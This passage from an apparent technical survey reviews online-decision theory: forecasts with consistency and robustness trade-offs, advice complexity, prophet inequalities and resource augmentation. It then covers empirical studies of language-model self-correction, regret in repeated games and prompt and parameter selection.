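Their own rule has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust in the forecast. The agent redesigns at occurrence λB if the forecast is at least B, and at occurrence B/λ otherwise, both rounded up. This guarantees a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ, or 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5. With B = 10, the worst cases are slightly better.

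| Forecast | Agent redesigns at | Worst case if right | Worst case if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 5th occurrence | 14 against 10 | 14 against 5 |
| Below 10 | 20th occurrence | same cost | 29 against 10 |

When the forecast is below 10, waiting until the 20th occurrence gains nothing, because if the forecast is correct, the fault never reaches even the tenth. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) therefore lets the agent redesign at the tenth occurrence. The exact figures are then 1.4 and 2.8, and the agent needs only one bit of information to tell it whether the fault will occur at least ten times.

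They also prove that no deterministic agent with a consistency of 1.4 can have a robustness below 2.8, however detailed its forecast. Suppose the forecast correctly predicts that the fault will occur 15 times. The designer's cost is 10, so the agent's cost can be at most 14, which means it must redesign by the fifth occurrence. Now suppose the agent gets the same forecast and redesigns at occurrence j, but the fault never occurs again. The agent's cost is j + 9 and the designer's is j. Since j is at most 5, the ratio is at least 14/5, or 2.8.

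For large B, this limit becomes the trade-off between 1 + λ and 1 + 1/λ. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) also gives the limit for agents that randomise. Such an agent with a robustness of γ has a consistency of at least γ ln(1 + 1/(γ − 1)). An agent with a robustness of 3 can lower its consistency from 1.5 to about 1.22 by choosing the moment at random.

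Kumar and colleagues set B = 100 and simulated faults that occurred between 1 and 400 times, with each number equally likely, then added random errors to the forecasts. With λ = 0.5, their deterministic rule had a lower average ratio than the best randomised rule without forecasts, even when the errors had a standard deviation of nearly 200. This result is less impressive because three quarters of the faults lasted beyond 100 occurrences, which favours early redesign even without a forecast. An agent that ignored the forecast and always redesigned at the 50th occurrence would have averaged about 1.50, also better than the randomised rule's 1.58.

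A forecast can also be a probability distribution over the number of occurrences. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) reports that using the whole distribution gives better consistency than the λ rule at B = 50 and a robustness of 1.7. But according to *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026), an agent that keeps its expected excess cost to order √B when the distribution is right must risk an excess of order B log B when it is wrong. For B = 10,000, these excesses are about 100 and 92,000, ignoring constants.

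### Learning how far to trust a forecast

A controller makes many small decisions instead of one large one, so it can change its mind about a forecast during the run. Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, start with a fixed level of trust. In the earlier boat example, if ŵ is the forecast of the wind's pushes, their controller is

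u(t) = −0.618 × [x(t) + λŵ(t) + 0.382λŵ(t+1) + 0.146λŵ(t+2) + …].

Here a larger λ means more trust in the forecast. With λ = 0 the controller is the H2 controller, and with λ = 1 and a perfect forecast it is the noncausal controller. If the wind pushes steadily by 1, the noncausal controller's cost is 1 per round, and the average cost of the controller with trust λ is as follows.

| λ | Forecast of 1 (right) | Forecast of −1 (wrong) |
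|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.89 |
| 1 | 1 | 11.47 |

In a worse case, the wind pushes only once, but the forecast predicts a push in every round. The noncausal cost is 0.447 however long the run lasts, while a controller with any fixed λ above zero keeps steering against wind that never comes. Li, Liu and Yue (2024), in *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions*, prove that if the consistency of a controller of this kind approaches 1 in long runs, its robustness has no upper bound.

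One way around this is to trust the forecast fully until its total error passes a tiny threshold, and then ignore it for good. Li, Yang and colleagues show that this gives a consistency of 1 and, in long runs, almost the best robustness possible without forecasts. But the method works poorly in practice because every real forecast has some error, so the controller would soon discard the forecast. Consistency and robustness only measure performance with perfect forecasts and the worst ones, so a method can score well on both and still make poor use of a forecast that is nearly right.

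The self-tuning controller instead chooses a new λ every round, using the value that would have given the lowest total cost on the forecasts and disturbances so far. The bound on its ratio contains a term of the form ε/(OPT + Cε), where ε is the forecast error, OPT is the noncausal cost and C is a constant. This term is close to zero when the forecasts are good and never exceeds 1/C, however bad they are. Another term grows as the disturbances and forecasts vary more, so the guarantee is useful mainly when both change smoothly.

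Li, Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot following a cloud-shaped path and on batteries at an electric-car charging station, including one day of real charging records. They repeated each test with random forecast errors and reported the worst run. In both, the self-tuning controller did nearly as well as the best fixed λ chosen in hindsight, at low and high error levels. It was also among the best controllers at balancing a pole on a moving cart, although it used a linear model of a nonlinear system. However, the outside force on the cart was constant, which suits a method that relies on smooth disturbances.

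A single λ works less well when a disturbance has several causes and only some are predictable, as when a drone faces steady wind and erratic rain. Li, Liu and Yue's controller, DISC, uses a statistical method to separate the mixed disturbance into its sources and learns a λ for each. In simulated flights, they varied the strength of the rain over a 32-fold range and ran five random tests at each level. DISC performed better at every level than the H2 controller, the self-tuning controller with one λ, and a controller that relied fully on every forecast.

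They also simulated voltage control in a power grid with homes, solar panels and a wind turbine. Partway through, the solar output turned into random noise and the wind output became regular. DISC's trust in the solar forecast fell and its trust in the wind forecast rose. The usual ways of separating the sources assume they are independent, which may not be true of sun and wind in the same storm.

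Another choice is how far ahead to look. Chen, Agarwal and colleagues (2015), in *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions*, study how to choose settings when changing them is penalised, assuming that forecast errors are random and grow further into the future. Averaging several overlapping plans then gives both a constant expected ratio and sublinear expected regret in nearly all cases where any method can, even if each plan covers only a fixed number of rounds. The best number of rounds depends on how the errors are related, not on how large they are. If the errors are independent, the agent should look as far ahead as it can, but if neighbouring errors are strongly correlated, a short window is best.

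Chen, Agarwal and colleagues also state that an agent that knows a fixed number of coming rounds exactly still cannot achieve both guarantees against an adversary. This is hard to reconcile with the later combination methods, which achieve both on bounded regions when the agent sees only the current cost before acting.

### Counting bits about the future

In rent-or-buy, one correct bit helps an agent as much as full foresight. The advice complexity of a problem is the number of bits an agent needs to reach a given ratio. *Online Algorithms with Advice* (Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues, 2017) explains the usual model. A trusted source knows the whole sequence and the agent's algorithm, and writes down whatever bits would help most. The agent reads as many as it wants, and the advice complexity is the largest number it reads on any sequence of a given length.

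In paging, one bit per request makes the agent optimal. The bit records whether an optimal designer would keep the requested page in the cache until its next request. The agent evicts only pages that the designer would not keep, so it never misses more often than the designer. A million requests therefore need at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes.

Far fewer bits of advice give a much weaker result. With a cache of k pages, a large but fixed number of bits is enough to bring the ratio arbitrarily close to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k for runs of any length. This is the best ratio a randomised agent can achieve without advice. To do better, the agent needs a number of bits that grows in proportion to the length of the run.

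Mikkelsen (2015), in *Randomization can be as helpful as a glimpse of the future*, proves that this is no coincidence. For paging, the k-server problem and other task systems with finitely many states, advice that grows more slowly than the length of the run helps exactly as much as random choices. Advice can match randomness because a source that knows the sequence can pick a good set of random choices from a short list. It does no better when the run consists of many independent copies of a difficult sequence, because advice about one copy is useless in the others and there is almost none for most of them.

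In the spaces where every randomised k-server rule has a ratio of at least order log² k, no sublinear amount of advice can lower the ratio below that order either.

Mikkelsen's method also gives a bound for the coin-flip game, in which an agent without advice fails half the time. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 40%, the agent needs at least 0.0072 bits of advice per round, or about 72 bits for 10,000 rounds. The total grows with the number of rounds, so a message of fixed length from the designer can't be enough once the run is long enough.

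These lower bounds are more useful than the algorithms, since nobody has a source of always-correct information about the future. The bounds apply to any information that fits into the given number of bits. For example, the length of a run takes only about log₂ T bits to write down, so knowing it cannot help a paging agent beat the best randomised ratio.

### Knowing the odds

An agent may know how likely each outcome is without knowing which one will occur. Suppose it tests n possible fixes one at a time. Each test reveals the fix's benefit, and the agent must then adopt that fix permanently or discard it. The benefits are independent, and the agent knows the distribution of each in advance. A designer with full foresight, called a prophet in this literature, adopts the best one.

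The prophet inequality, which Ulrich Krengel and Louis Sucheston published in the 1970s, guarantees the agent at least half the prophet's expected benefit. Zhang (2026) gives a short proof in *Threshold Rules for the Classical Prophet Inequality*. Let M be the highest benefit among the n fixes. The agent adopts the first fix whose benefit exceeds τ = E[M]/2, half the prophet's expected benefit. Let p be the probability that at least one fix exceeds τ.

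We can split the agent's benefit into τ and a surplus above τ. The agent adopts something with probability p, so the first part is worth pτ on average. For the surplus, the agent reaches any given fix with probability at least 1 − p, because with that probability no fix exceeds τ and it tests them all. Whether it reaches a fix depends only on the earlier ones, so the expected surplus is at least 1 − p times the sum of all the possible surpluses. That sum is at least E[M] − τ. Altogether,

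agent's expected benefit ≥ pτ + (1 − p)(E[M] − τ) = E[M]/2,

because τ and E[M] − τ are both E[M]/2.

A standard example shows why half is the limit. The first fix always has a benefit of 1. The second has a benefit of 100 with probability 1/100 and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected benefit is 1 whichever it chooses. The prophet takes the second fix when it is worth 100 and the first otherwise, for an expected benefit of 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. Making the large benefit rarer and proportionally larger brings the ratio of the agent's expected benefit to the prophet's as close to half as we like.

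The agent can secure half without knowing the distributions if it has one past sample from each and uses the highest as its threshold. *The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set* (2018) points out that multiplying this threshold by any fixed number other than 1 destroys the guarantee. For example, if there is only one fix and its benefit is always 1, an agent that multiplies the threshold by 1.1 never adopts it.

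The guarantee does not carry over to costs, which matters for an agent trying to limit its failures. *Minimization Prophet Inequality with Bounded Costs* (2026) describes a case in which one option costs 1 and the next also costs 1 on average. If the second costs 100 with probability 1/100 and nothing otherwise, the agent's expected cost is 1 but the prophet's is only 0.01. Rarer, larger costs make the ratio grow without limit. The ratio stays finite if no cost can be more than b times another, since any choice is then within a factor of b of the best one.

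### More room than the designer

Instead of giving the agent information, we can give it more resources than the designer in the comparison. Computer scientists call this resource augmentation. Sleator and Tarjan analysed it for paging in 1985. If the agent uses LRU with a cache of k pages and the designer has only h, the agent's misses are at most

k/(k − h + 1)

times the designer's, plus a constant. With equal caches of 100 pages the factor is 100, but it falls to about 9.1 if the designer has 90 pages and to about 1.96 if the designer has 50.

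This follows from the blocks of k different pages, in each of which LRU misses at most k times. After the first request of a block, the designer's cache holds the requested page and at most h − 1 others. From the second request through the first request of the next block, the requests include k different pages other than that one. The cache held at most h − 1 of them, so the designer misses at least k − h + 1 times.

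An agent can be within a factor of 1.96 of the designer and still perform badly. If the requests cycle through 101 pages, LRU with 100 pages misses every time. In every 100 requests, a designer with 100 pages misses once, and one with 50 pages misses 51 times. The factor falls from 100 to 1.96 only because the second designer has less memory. The bound is most useful to someone deciding how much memory to buy. If full foresight would give acceptable results with 50 pages, LRU with 100 will have less than twice as many misses over a long run of requests.

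### What each kind of help requires

| Help | Result | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in rent-or-buy, B = 10 | Ratio of 1.4 if right and 2.8 if wrong, compared with 1.9 without it | Nothing, but the gain depends on accuracy |
| One bit per request, cache of 100 | Ratio of 1, compared with 100 | Every bit is right |
| Odds of each benefit | At least half the prophet's benefit | Known odds or past samples, independent benefits, and no costs |
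| Cache of 100 against 50 | Ratio of about 1.96, compared with 100 against an equal cache | The smaller cache is an acceptable standard |

For a single large decision, a designer can provide all the foresight needed in advance, because one reliable bit may be enough. But over a long run of unrelated disturbances, any fixed message eventually becomes too short to help much. The agent then needs either new information as it goes, from forecasts or a mentor, or enough spare capacity to manage without it.

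## How do language-model agents measure up?

A language-model agent can reread its answer, run a test or look back at its results, and then try again. Most researchers who measure this compare the revised answer with the agent's first answer, and only a few have measured regret.

### Revising an answer without help

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside information. They asked each model for an answer, followed by up to two rounds of critique and revision. They also repeated an earlier method that uses the correct answers to decide when to stop. These are the percentages of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test.

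| Model | Test | First answer | After two revisions | Stopping once correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the correct answers, every model got worse on every test. With them, accuracy cannot fall, because the model revises only wrong answers. Gains made this way are weak evidence of skill. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two random guesses among the remaining options would fix half the errors on average. That would have raised GPT-4's accuracy to 91%, compared with the 85.5% it reached.

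Whether revision helps depends on two rates. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and revision repairs a share f of the wrong answers but spoils a share b of the right ones. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − p) × f > p × b.

If a model gets 90% of its answers right and self-correction spoils 2% of those, it must repair more than 18% of its wrong answers to raise its overall accuracy. At the same spoilage rate, a more accurate model must repair a larger share. With a reliable check, the model spoils no right answers, so any repair raises accuracy.

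Huang and colleagues also argue that a fair test must allow the same number of answers to each method being compared. When three copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, producing nine answers to each, accuracy was 83.0%. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Earlier researchers had reported that self-correction raised a score from 44 to 67 on a writing task with required words, but their first prompt had left out some of the instructions. With full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1.

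### Newer models and easier checks

The 2023 finding no longer holds in general. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, again without outside feedback, and found an overall gain on every benchmark, though its size depended heavily on the task. The table shows two of the tasks. SAT problems involve finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions. Figures are percentages of all questions.

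| Model | Task | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6 | 93.6 | 17.9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 11.0 | 13.5 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Last Exam | 34.2 | 35.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

On the SAT problems, where the formula itself is a reliable check, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about three quarters of its right answers but gained slightly more new ones than it lost. That looks more like answering again from scratch than finding errors. In the word game Codenames, the same model changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

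Stav and colleagues also had two stronger models rate the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, by how easy their answers are to check. Subtasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Stav and colleagues compared revision only with a single first answer, not with a majority vote using the same amount of compute, so some of the gain may come from trying twice.

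It is less clear whether stronger models correct themselves better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites Li's finding that weaker models repair a larger share of their own errors, because stronger models' errors are deeper. Figures from Stav and colleagues fit this on the open-ended part of the reasoning benchmark, where Gemini 3 Pro repaired about 9% of its wrong answers and the other four models repaired 14% to 24%. But on the SAT problems, Gemini 3 Pro repaired all of its errors, while the weakest model, Mistral Large, repaired only half. Longer reasoning does not always help either, since *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) finds that when small models correct themselves, accuracy falls once the reasoning passes some length.

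### What the feedback contains

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much more outside feedback can do than mark an answer wrong. Suppose an agent must find a hidden solution of L steps, with s possibilities for each step. The paper's measure of difficulty, the transfer eluder dimension, is roughly the number of attempts from which the agent can still learn something new.

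| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows like | L = 10, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | s^L | 9.8 million |
| Which step is the first wrong one | s × L | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full solution | constant | constant |

If the agent learns only that the whole solution is wrong, it may have to try every combination of steps, but if it learns where the first error is, it can work out the steps one at a time.

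Xu and colleagues give an algorithm, HELiX, whose regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(3/4) times the square root of this difficulty, up to logarithmic factors. Because the agent never sees its reward, the guarantee assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true description of the problem, that the agent can tell which hypotheses a comment contradicts, and that the comments are not systematically misleading. In experiments with Battleship and Minesweeper, language models did better with HELiX than with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

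### Regret in simple games of choice

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024; ICLR 2025), Park, Liu and colleagues measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o and three weaker models. Regret here is how much more a model lost than it would have by choosing the single best action in every round. In each round they showed the model what each of two actions had lost in every earlier round, on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked for the probability of choosing each one next. They did not tell the model to minimise regret.

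The models' regret usually appeared sublinear when losses were random, drifted steadily or followed a wave. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than standard algorithms with proven guarantees. Results were similar when several models played repeated games against each other, including 50 random games with three players and 50 with four.

Over 500 rounds, GPT-4o did less well, even though Park and colleagues had shortened its input to each action's total loss. On one kind of random loss, its regret grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.6 for exponential weights. At those rates, a run ten times as long lowers average regret per round by 29% for GPT-4o and 60% for exponential weights.

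A finite experiment cannot prove that regret is sublinear, and the two tests used here are fairly lenient. One requires average regret to fall in more than half the rounds, and the other requires the fitted exponent to be below 1. An agent whose regret after t rounds is t + 1 would pass both even though its regret is linear, because its average regret is 1 + 1/t, which keeps falling.

The clearest failures came from two sequences that Park and colleagues designed to cause them. When the better action alternated exactly, GPT-4 detected the pattern and had low regret. The researchers then made the pattern noisy, so that in round t the worse action lost a random amount between 9 and 10 and the better one lost 25/t, capped at 10. Choosing each action half the time would have given almost no regret, but the researchers could not rule out that GPT-4's regret grew linearly.

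The second sequence set each round's losses after GPT-4 stated its probabilities, so that the action it favoured lost 10 and the other lost nothing. An agent that puts 70% on its favourite every round loses 7 per round on average, while the better fixed action averages at most 5, so the agent's regret is at least 2 per round. Only an agent that stays close to 50–50 avoids this. GPT-4 again failed the tests for sublinear regret, as did the newer GPT-4 Turbo.

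GPT-4's performance also depended on how the history was presented. In one 500-round run, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did better than any fixed action when it was given the full list of losses, but when it was given only the totals, its regret was far higher than that of the standard algorithms, presumably because totals omit the order of events.

*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) lists further failures from 2024 and 2025, including models exploring too little without outside help and coping badly with change. The stronger models released since then may do much better.

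### Training on regret

As a remedy, Park and colleagues also propose training a model directly on regret. The training program generates many sequences of losses, runs the model on each, and adjusts its parameters to lower some function of its regret. Nobody has to label the right action in advance. After this training, transformers, the type of network behind language models, had sublinear regret on both of the sequences that GPT-4 had trouble with.

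What does such training produce? Park and Ozdaglar answer this for a very small network with a single attention layer. They prove that one setting of its parameters at which training can come to rest makes the network choose action i with probability proportional to

e^(−k × total loss of action i so far),

where k is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This is exponential weights, with k as the learning rate. The network was never shown that algorithm.

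The theorem applies only when the training losses are independent and normally distributed and training minimises the square of the regret, which oddly also penalises doing better than the best fixed action. It shows that training does not push the model away from this setting, but not that training will reach it or that no better setting exists. It also does not cover full language models, which have many layers and learn from text.

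Park and Ozdaglar prove a similar result for swap regret. This measure compares the agent with a designer who can choose a replacement for each action and apply it everywhere the agent used that action. Suppose an agent alternates between A and B and always picks the one that fails. Over T rounds it fails T times, while always choosing A or always choosing B would fail T/2 times, so ordinary regret is T/2. A designer who swaps every A for B and every B for A never fails, so swap regret is T. If all players in a repeated game have sublinear swap regret, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by such swaps.

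### Choosing prompts and parameters at work

The agents in these tests choose between abstract actions. Kim and colleagues study a system closer to real use, which picks a prompt and a set of model parameters before each task. A coding agent, for example, may work on one task after another in the same workspace. If it switches from configuration a to configuration b, it continues from the code it wrote under a.

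Their comparator is the best single pair of prompt and parameters, used from the first round with its own history, so this is policy regret. Let a candidate's own-history loss in a round be the loss it would have had there if the agent had used it from the start. The agent's excess loss is then exactly the sum of three parts:

- **Selection regret** is the total own-history loss of the candidates the agent chose, minus that of the best candidate available to it.
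- **Restriction** is the loss of the best available candidate, minus that of the best pair overall.
- **The state effect** is the agent's actual loss, minus the own-history loss of the candidates it chose.

Restriction can never be negative. The state effect can be, because a candidate may inherit better work than it would have produced itself.

Kim and colleagues give two examples of linear policy regret, both much like the two-door problem. In the first, the agent's first prompt puts it permanently in a state where every prompt has a loss of 1 per round, while the other prompt would have led to a state with no loss. Its policy regret is T − 1, although its ordinary regret is zero. In the second, the agent cannot know which prompt leads where, and its expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in one of the two possible environments.

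A guarantee is possible if choices stop affecting the loss after m rounds. The agent uses a lazy version of exponential weights. After each round it keeps its candidate with probability e^(−η × the candidate's loss) and otherwise draws a new one, so it rarely switches and spends few rounds with a mixed history. With N equally weighted candidates, policy regret is at most

2√(ln N × (T/8 + m(T − 1))).

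The agent must learn every candidate's own-history loss after each round, which in practice means running all the candidates side by side. If it sees only its own loss, it has to keep each choice for a block of rounds, and the bound rises to order T^(2/3).

### More regret, fewer failures

Kim and colleagues tested selection with Qwen3.5-9B on 1,034 questions from Spider, the database-query benchmark. They got 24 candidates by combining six prompts with four sets of parameters (the original set and three they had trained further). They repeated the training three times and averaged the results. The questions are independent, so there is no state effect.

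When the system could choose only among the prompts, its selection regret was 8.9 failures. When it could choose among all 24 pairs, its selection regret was 15.4. But the best prompt with the original parameters failed 351 times and the best pair only 299.7 times, so restricting the choice to prompts added 51.3 failures. Overall, the prompt-only system failed about 45 more times.

| What the system could choose | Candidates | Failures with exponential weights | Failures of one candidate chosen beforehand |
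|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 359.9 | 351.0 |
| Parameters | 4 | 319.4 | 313.7 |
| One or the other | 9 | 325.4 | 313.7 |
| Both | 24 | 315.0 | 309.3 |

For the last column, Kim and colleagues tried the candidates on separate development questions, picked the best, and kept it throughout. This did better on average than learning during the run in all four cases. The prompt-only result does not depend on the further training, but the other three rest on only three training runs, so those differences are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a designer can replace online selection with ordinary testing beforehand when the test questions resemble the real ones.

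The advantage of choosing both also seems to come from having more candidates. When each system had only four candidates, choosing parameters alone led to 19.7 more failures than the best pair, slightly fewer than the 20.9 from choosing pairs. That difference is about as large as its standard error.

The state effect was measured on SParC, a set of dialogues in which the model's earlier queries stay in view. Over 1,203 turns, lazy exponential weights had a selection regret of 26.1 failures and a state effect of 0.4. The proven limit for the two together is about 251. Drawing a new candidate every turn gave a state effect of −2.0, so mixed histories may have helped a little, but the uncertainty is nearly as large as the effect.

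Those dialogues last at most five turns, so inherited damage has little time to build up. Kim and colleagues found a much larger effect in artificial tests where mixed histories were harmful. Over 4,096 rounds, the agent that drew a new candidate each time had an excess loss of 590, while the lazy agent had an excess loss of 149. When mixed histories were helpful, the lazy agent had the higher excess loss. It is still unclear which case a real coding workspace resembles.

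### Agents that write their own fixes

All of these candidates existed before the run. Reflective agents instead write down lessons from their failures and reuse them, without changing the model's parameters. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which such an agent provably has sublinear policy regret. Regret is measured against the best procedure in a given class that stays within the same resource limits, and the class includes procedures that write their own fixes.

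They checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. This makes errors in the mathematics very unlikely, but what Lean verified is an implication. If an agent meets the conditions, its average regret vanishes. Li and colleagues state that anyone applying the theorem must establish the conditions for their own agent. In outline, these are:

- As long as the agent lacks a suitable fix, each attempt must produce one, validate it and store it with at least some fixed probability ρ. The number of attempts must keep growing with the length of the run.
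- The stored fixes must come ever closer to the comparator's quality, and the tasks lost while writing them must grow more slowly than T.
- The scores the agent learns from must be right on average, even if it discards some of them.
- The agent must behave almost like a reference algorithm, a form of exponential weights with a growing set of candidates. The total effect of any differences must grow more slowly than T.
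- The influence of past choices must be limited, and the comparator must not change its policy too often.

The first condition is probably the hardest to check. If ρ, the chance that an attempt proposes the right fix, is 0.1, then the chance that 50 attempts all fail is about 0.5%. But if the model never proposes the right fix, ρ is zero and more attempts do not help. The agent must also recognise a good fix when it writes one. The models of 2023 failed at this, and newer ones still struggle when answers are hard to check.

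Li and colleagues construct an agent that satisfies all the conditions. It makes k attempts to write a verified fix and handles k² + k tasks. Its regret is at most 2.69k + k²/2^k + 1/4, where the middle term covers the chance that every attempt fails. For k = 100, this bound is about 270 over 10,100 tasks, or 0.027 per task, whereas an agent that never reflects has a regret of 10,100. The agent is a mathematical construction that follows fixed templates, so it proves that the conditions can all be met at once, but not that any language model meets them.

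### The comparators still to test

*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers and describes the usual comparator as the best fixed option, or the best policy when the right option depends on the situation. The experiments in this section mostly fit that description, but the self-correction studies use an even weaker standard, the model's own first answer.

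The limited-change designer and the competitive ratio are both missing, although the limited-change designer would suit agents whose tasks change over time. Park and colleagues define regret against the best action in every round, which comes close to full foresight, but their main results use the best fixed action. Both gaps would be easy to fill for Spider, because Kim and colleagues already have every candidate's result on every question. The number of questions that all 24 candidates failed is the number the full-foresight designer would fail, and a short calculation would give the number for a designer limited to S changes.

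Measuring policy regret in a persistent workspace would take far more work, because each candidate needs its own run from the start. Comparing 24 candidates would require 24 complete runs in addition to the agent's own.
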